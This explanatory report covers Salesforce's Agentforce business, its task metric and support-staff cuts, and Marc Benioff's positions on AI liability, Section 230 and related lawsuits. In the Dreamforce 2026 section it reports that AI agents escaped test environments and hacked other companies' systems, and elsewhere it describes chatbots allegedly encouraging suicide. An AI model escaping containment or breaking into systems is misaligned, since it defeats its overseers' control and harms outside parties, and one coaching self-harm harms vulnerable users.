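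At Meta, Shih led a new Business AI group meant to give companies of every size access to Meta's AI. About 200 million businesses a month used Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to reach customers. The Decoder's *Meta launches business AI division under former Salesforce AI CEO Clara Shih* describes the group as Meta's first major push of this kind.

Shih stayed at Meta for about a year. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Chief Revenue Officer Exits in Broad Leadership Reshuffle* (2025) reported on November 18 that she was stepping back after the unexpected death of her father. A second explanation, compatible with the first, emerged in 2026. Angelo's *'You feel radicalized'* (2026) reports that she had watched AI agents outperform her best workers and has since built a nonprofit to help young people find jobs. Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job* introduces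 an interview in which she explains why she expects AI to displace early-career jobs.

Her forecast is disputed. Earlier guests on the same podcast series, including the heads of Box and Amazon Web Services, doubted that AI would wipe out large numbers of jobs. The forecast is also a change of emphasis for Shih, who in 2023 talked about AI "augmenting every employee".

### Evans, Thattai and Inzerillo

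Evans succeeded Shih as executive vice president and general manager of AI, without the chief executive title. He had co-founded two startups that Salesforce bought, RelateIQ and Airkit.ai. He announced his departure in February 2026. Madhav Thattai, who had been Agentforce's chief operating officer, took over as its general manager.

Thattai works under Joe Inzerillo, the president of enterprise and AI technology, who oversees Agentforce and Slack, the company's workplace messaging service. Martin (2026), in *Huge Exec Shakeup at Salesforce as New Head of Agentforce Revealed*, counts six new or promoted leaders after several executives left, including the heads of Slack and Tableau and the chief trust officer. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company's strategy was "institutionalized, not individualized". Salesforce does not appear to have announced a new head of Agentforce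 since then.

The reorganization narrowed the post. Shih was responsible for AI in every Salesforce product, while Thattai's title covers one platform, and the executive with the broader role also runs a messaging service. Losing the title probably mattered less, because Slack's new head, Rob Seaman, is also a general manager. For customers, the main effect is that employees now assign work to agents in Slack, largely through its assistant, Slackbot. The merger has also made Agentforce's progress harder to follow, because the company's main usage count now includes Slack's AI features.

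### Revenue and tasks

Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, rose quickly from a small base. Alpha Spread, an investor site, lists $540 million for the quarter ended October 2025, more than four times the figure a year before. Salesforce (2025) counted 9,500 paid deals by then. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) gives about $1.2 billion for the quarter ended April 2026 and more than $1.5 billion for the one ended July.

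Salesforce published no separate revenue figure for Agentforce for the quarter ended October 31, 2026. Faisal points out that the number was still rising when the company stopped reporting it. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) therefore set the new usage count beside older revenue figures, including about $3.9 billion for Agentforce and Data 360 combined. That figure is a poor substitute because a company can pay for Data 360 without using agents.

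Salesforce (2026) now divides its revenue into two main categories, one of which is confusingly named "Agentforce Apps". The company explains that Agentforce is embedded in every application, so the category appears to include ordinary sales and service software, and its total does not measure revenue from agents.

Instead of revenue, Salesforce reported that its AI had completed 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from a restated 4 billion in the previous quarter. It calls these tasks Agentic Work Units, a measure it introduced in February 2026. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines one as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent" and gives as examples processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning or invoking a tool.

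This is much less than most people would call a task. In the router case, looking up the parcel and ordering a replacement are two tool calls, so one complaint could count as at least two units. The definition doesn't require that the customer get the router, or even a correct answer. An agent that takes unnecessary steps can therefore score more units than one that solves the problem directly.

The count has also shifted over time. Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* reported 771 million units for the quarter ended January 2026 and 2.4 billion in total. The next quarter added 1.6 billion, which should have brought the total to about 4 billion, but Salesforce reported 3.8 billion. The later restatement makes comparisons with these early figures even less reliable. Most of the units come from inside customers' offices. Service agents, the type that handled the router complaint, accounted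 for 232 million of the 1.6 billion, or about 15 percent.

Salesforce argues that the Agentic Work Unit is a better measure than the token counts the industry had been using. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) reports the company's argument that counting tokens is a vanity metric. Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026) quotes Benioff as saying that the value "isn't in the token" but in the work the platform does with it. He is right about tokens, though less than three months earlier Salesforce had listed its own total of 3.2 trillion at the top of its results. CustomerThink's *The Illusion of Value* calls the new unit the "bad query" of the AI era. The number of cases resolved without a repeat complaint would be more useful, and Salesforce could collect it from its own support desk.

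### The support jobs

That support desk is the company's best-known example of what agents can do. In a podcast interview published around the start of September 2025, Benioff said Salesforce had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because agents had taken over much of the work. The company then explained that it had stopped filling many vacant support posts and had moved hundreds of people into other jobs, such as sales. Fewer people therefore lost their jobs than the drop of about 4,000 posts suggests.

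By February 2026, Salesforce said its AI agents handled 96 percent of support cases on their own. If so, the remaining 4 percent must be slow and difficult, because the company had cut its support staff by only 44 percent. Many of the cases the agents handled may be simple questions that had taken employees little time. Salesforce did not say how many of those customers got what they needed, so the figure is stronger evidence of saved labor than of good service.

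### The sceptics and the company's reply

TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* (August 25, 2026) describes customers who are unsure whether their data is ready for agents.

The company-wide accounts support this reading. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter ended October 2026, up 13 percent. But $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce had bought. Without it, growth was between 8 and 9 percent, about the same as a year earlier. Agentforce's last published figure, $1.5 billion a year, is about 3 percent of the revenue Salesforce expects for the full fiscal year, so even very fast growth in Agentforce adds little to the total.

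Benioff responded on the August earnings call, the day after the TechRadar article. Millward (2026) reports in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* that he said outside agents' use of Salesforce's applications had grown sixfold, and that the leading AI models "depend on" CRM and do not replace it. The company also reported that 2,000 more paying customers had put its agents into live use during the quarter, and that very few customers were leaving. The increase in live customers is the most persuasive evidence, since a company can sign a deal and never use the product. Half of the new bookings came from customers buying more usage, which suggests that some found the agents worth paying for again.

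In December, Salesforce's shares fell more than 10 percent in after-hours trading after the company forecast growth of 8 to 10 percent for the next quarter, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. Benioff told analysts that the core business was durable and that AI adoption was accelerating.

Salesforce is also buying companies that do what Agentforce does. It completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a customer-service AI company, during the quarter, and in November agreed to buy another, Cresta, for $2.7 billion. The two prices total more than four times Agentforce's last published annual revenue. Salesforce may be buying into a fast-growing market, or it may have found that its own agents were not good enough at customer service, and outsiders will find it harder to tell which once it combines the products.

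## Marc Benioff on trust, liability and regulation

For almost a decade, Benioff has spoken for Salesforce on how to govern AI. He has consistently said that companies must earn trust and answer for the harm they do, but he has wavered on whether governments should require them to.

In March 2017 Benioff told an IBM conference that the world was going through a "crisis of trust" and that AI needed guardrails. He wanted companies, individuals and organizations with principles to lead the effort, according to the IT Pro article *Marc Benioff*. He shared the stage with IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, whose company had just agreed to connect its Watson AI system to Einstein.

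At Dreamforce in September 2023, Benioff promised customers that "your data is not our product". Cawley (2023), in *Salesforce CEO on AI*, also quotes him as saying that the companies behind generative AI had "mostly" stolen their data, and that he calls their models' hallucinations lies. His promise covered customers' records, which the Trust Layer was meant to protect. It did not cover the text Salesforce used to train its own models, and that text later led to a lawsuit.

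Benioff went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that he called for more regulation and said some AI models had become "suicide coaches". He argued that social media had done harm around the world because it was "fully unregulated", and that AI was repeating the pattern. He said the one regulation technology companies love is Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Angelo (2026), in *Billionaire Marc Benioff challenges the AI sector*, notes that he had criticized the law since 2019 and repeatedly called for its abolition. At Davos he asked for it to be "reshaped".

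By Dreamforce in September 2026, his tone had changed. Herrera (2026) interviewed him on September 15 for *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*. Benioff dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, a fear that had just led an Anthropic researcher to resign. He backed product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm done by defective products, and compared AI companies to carmakers. He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI. He said companies should anticipate and prevent harm, and rank their values so that they know which comes first in a conflict. He also proposed a list, like the Fortune 500, that would rank companies by their ethics.

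A local television station asked Benioff about new laws the same day. "I think that we already have regulations around the models," he replied, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026).

### The AI for Good Global Commission

Between those two appearances, on July 2, 2026, Benioff launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, who co-chairs it, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the UN telecommunications agency, the ITU. The commission is separate from the UN scientific panel on which Savarese sits.

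Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) lists 44 founding members. They include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, ministers from Nigeria, Singapore and several other countries, and the heads of UNESCO and the World Trade Organization. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic each have a senior executive on the commission, while OpenAI and Meta have none.

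The Commission can publish advice but cannot make or enforce rules. Its members can pledge money or change what their own organizations do. Carey (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Co-Chairs Global AI Commission*, points out that the governments of the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no seat on the Commission. He compares it with the Global Partnership on AI, which was backed by 29 countries, including the United States. A Brookings Institution review found that the partnership had produced little of use, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, absorbed the partnership in 2024.

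The Broadband Commission, on which the founders modeled this one, is a better precedent. It had no power to make rules either, but Carey says it gets credit for shaping the world's priorities on internet access. The new Commission is best placed to do something similar, because 2.2 billion people are still offline and several of its members run telephone companies.

The AI for Good Global Commission was due to hold its first meeting on July 8 in Geneva. Benioff said it would cover infrastructure, trust and safety, and uses of AI in health, education, food security and disaster response. The Commission does not appear to have published any recommendations or commitments since then. Its website profile, *Co-Chair — Marc Benioff*, is closer to advertising than to policy, crediting him with "leading the Agentic AI revolution with Agentforce".

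### January and September compared

Benioff's statements in January and September can be read as one policy. His only specific demand at Davos was a change to Section 230, which blocks certain lawsuits. Product liability works through lawsuits, so weakening that immunity is consistent with relying on product liability, and neither requires an agency to license or inspect models. In March 2026, between the two statements, a California jury also found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. By September Benioff could reasonably have thought that existing law was working better than it had seemed to in January.

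On the other hand, he had blamed the harm on a lack of regulation, and changing Section 230 would take an act of Congress. He does not seem to have repeated his call for that change in September. In his answer to ABC7, he also mentioned people's "political orientations". President Trump had tried to block state AI laws by executive order, and the weekend before Dreamforce he called warnings of an AI doomsday exaggerated. Benioff told Herrera that he had not spoken to Trump recently about AI safety, so there is no direct evidence that politics changed his mind.

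The second reading fits the record better. Benioff still wants AI companies to pay for the harm they do, but he has stopped asking the government to make sure they can be sued.

### What Section 230 covers

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. Courts have read this protection broadly. In 2019, the court in *Force v. Facebook* held that it also covered algorithms that had connected members of Hamas with one another.

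A chatbot is different because the company's own model writes the answer. The statute counts anyone who helps create information, even in part, as a provider of it, so an AI company would seem to be responsible for what its chatbot writes. Two of the law's drafters, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have said that it does not protect generative AI. A company could reply that its model only rearranges other people's writing at a user's request, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a page. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists Section 230 among the defenses that AI companies may raise.

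At Davos, Benioff skipped over this dispute and said that if a language model coaches a child into suicide, its makers are "not responsible because of Section 230". An AI company might try that defense, but no court was required to accept it.

Section 230's protection is also weakening for social media companies. Claimants now sue over the design of a service, which is the company's own work, rather than over what users posted. Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, reports that a California judge again rejected the Section 230 defense in November 2025 and sent three such cases to trial.

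### What a claimant has to prove

Getting past Section 230 only opens the door. In a product liability case over a chatbot, the claimant then has to show that

1. the chatbot is a product and not a service;
2. it has a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning;
3. the defect caused the harm;
4. the harm is of a kind that this law covers, mainly injury, death or damage to property.

The first point is already in dispute. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a boy's suicide, the company argued that its chatbot was a service. In 2025 the judge let the mother's claim go ahead, treating the chatbot as a product because her complaint was about specific design features. But in the case against Meta and YouTube, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court would not extend product liability to social media. The claimant won on negligence, which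 requires proof that the company was careless, whether or not a product is involved.

In California, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In that weighing, it matters a great deal whether the company could have used a safer alternative. A safer alternative is hard to identify for a language model because no programmer wrote the harmful sentence. National Law Review cites Amodei's April 2025 admission that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another.

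Causation is even harder to prove when a person makes the final decision. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit over a shooting at a Florida university. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

Much of this debate stems from *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after what his family's lawyer called months of encouragement from ChatGPT. His parents sued in August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They say OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help them show that a safer design was available.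 On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

In late January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the courts to handle *Raine* together with similar cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 of them, and National Law Review counts 12. The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), has "product" in its title, but OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service". The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a summary of eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

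*Raine* appears to be still pending, without a verdict or settlement. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that also represents the Raines, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It expects them to join the same proceeding.

### Where liability works and where it fails

Liability works well for cases like *Raine*, which has a known victim, a written record of the conversations, and a defendant that can afford to pay. The court can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents. Legislators did not have to foresee this danger, and every other chatbot maker now has a financial reason to prevent it. But a lawsuit is slow and starts only after someone has been hurt. Benioff told Herrera that companies must be responsible "before people are hurt", and a lawsuit can bring that about only by making companies fear the next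 one.

That fear has a limit. Suppose a precaution costs *B* and removes a probability *p* of a harm costing *L*. The precaution is worth taking if *B* is less than *pL*. But a company can lose no more than its total assets *A*, and it pays only if the victims can prove their case, which happens with probability *q*. The company's own expected loss is therefore

$$p \times q \times \min(L, A)$$

A $1 billion precaution that removes a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster prevents an expected $10 billion of harm. But a company with $50 billion in assets can't pay more than that in damages. Even if it were certain to lose in court, the precaution would reduce its expected losses by only $500 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so it would skip it on financial grounds. In the worst case, human extinction, no one would be left to bring or hear a claim.

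The difficulty of proving a defect is a separate weakness. "Only [tech] companies know what's going on in their lab," Benioff said in the same interview, and he concluded that they must hold themselves responsible. His observation supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because if outsiders cannot see what happened, they cannot prove a defect, and *q* is small. Rules on disclosure, outside inspection or compulsory insurance would help, but each would probably need a new law.

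The case for relying on liability depends largely on whether Benioff is right to dismiss the largest risks. If AI can cause only harms of the size courts deal with every year, liability may be nearly enough. But his comparison with cars suggests that even then it would not be enough, since carmakers have to meet federal safety standards and recall dangerous vehicles as well as face lawsuits.

### The debate at Dreamforce 2026

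Three of the most powerful people in AI appeared with Benioff on September 15. Safety dominated the day, partly because AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems (Kelly, 2026, *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay three days earlier arguing that the industry should slow down. On stage he too used a comparison with cars (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He described a carmaker that believes it has the best safety record when a rival has an accident, perhaps with its brakes. He said the company should examine its own record anyway, invest more in safety, and then organize the industry to set standards for everyone.

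OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the incident a terrifying wake-up call and said companies should pace development so that safety stays ahead of what the models can do.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. "We don't need any new laws," he said. "We don't need new regulations." He argued that speed and safety are compatible, and that a company that lacks confidence in a product's safety should not release it. This advice does not address the escapes, because the agents did their damage during testing, before any release.

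Benioff told reporters, possibly from Stanciuc's publication, The Next Web, that the laboratories can set their own pace and must be held accountable. His position on new laws is close to Huang's, though he puts more weight on what happens after a failure. He did not join Amodei and Altman in asking for a slower pace. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) groups Altman with Huang and Benioff as preferring self-regulation to legal constraint, and says Amodei was slightly open to legal constraint. It also reports that the industry's leaders unanimously rejected slowing AI down, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay and Altman's call for a slower pace.

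### Interests and conduct

The debate took place at a sales event. Albertson (2026) writes in *AI progress and responsibility* that Salesforce arranged the appearances by Amodei and Huang to promote its new Koa model, which it built on Nvidia's open Nemotron models, and a closer integration with Anthropic's Claude. Salesforce also invests in some of the laboratories that Benioff wants to hold responsible.

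Benioff supports liability even though these ties give him a reason to protect the laboratories, since a large judgment against Anthropic would hurt Salesforce too. But product liability threatens Salesforce itself much less than it threatens the maker of a consumer chatbot. If an agent misquotes a price and a customer loses revenue, nobody has been injured, and the customer normally has to sue under its contract, which usually caps the damages.

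Salesforce has also used Section 230 in its own defense. A girl and her mother sued Salesforce for selling software to Backpage, a classified-ads site where traffickers had advertised the girl. In 2023, a federal appeals court rejected Salesforce's argument that Section 230 barred the claim. Benioff's remark about companies that love Section 230 applied to his own, though a company may use any defense the law allows while its chief executive campaigns to change that law.

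In a January 2024 interview, Benioff said of the AI industry that "all the training data has been stolen", and he proposed a standard set of data for which creators would get paid. On October 15, 2025, the novelists Molly Tanzer and Jennifer Gilmore sued Salesforce for copyright infringement and quoted those words against him. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) sets out their case, which concerns Books3, a collection of about 196,640 books copied from a pirate site.

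According to the complaint, Salesforce's researchers wrote in their paper that all versions of CodeGen were first trained on The Pile, a larger collection that included Books3. When Salesforce released its XGen language models in June 2023, it published a chart listing "RedPajama-Books", another copy of Books3, among the training data. The novelists allege that the company removed the chart around September 2023 and later called the data "legally compliant". That September, Benioff said at Dreamforce that other companies had mostly stolen their data.

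Salesforce declined to comment when the suit began, as Reuters' *Salesforce sued by authors over artificial intelligence software* (2025) reported. In court it denies infringement and says that any use it made of the books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* describes June 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta that give this defense some support, although both judges observed that different economic evidence could matter. The Anthropic judge also held that building a permanent library of pirated books was a separate use and not a fair one, and the authors suing Salesforce rely on that part of the ruling. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

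Five authors now lead the case and want to represent everyone whose books Salesforce used. The *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2026) shows that the two sides disagreed over the schedule. Salesforce wanted the court to rule on fair use before deciding whether the authors could represent a wider group. On March 16, 2026, Judge Charles Breyer adopted the authors' schedule, under which both questions proceed together, and ordered private mediation. The two sides have until July 2027 to gather evidence, and written arguments will run until March 2028. The judge has not set a trial date, so a ruling on whether Salesforce took the books lawfully is probably more than a year away.

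At an internal event in Las Vegas in February 2026, Benioff asked international employees to stand and then joked that US immigration officers were in the building. TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*, an opinion piece, says he reportedly repeated the joke in his keynote. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest. They also feared that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use Agentforce to automate work such as handling tip-line reports, in breach of Salesforce's ethical-use policies.

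The letter's warning about what the agency could do with the software is weaker than evidence that the agency had done it. But the agency's parent department was a long-standing Salesforce customer, and employees had protested against that business since 2018. In September, Benioff proposed that companies rank their values and hold themselves to the ranking. Salesforce's published principles promise "equal and inalienable protections for all individuals", and the employees who signed the letter were asking Benioff to apply them.
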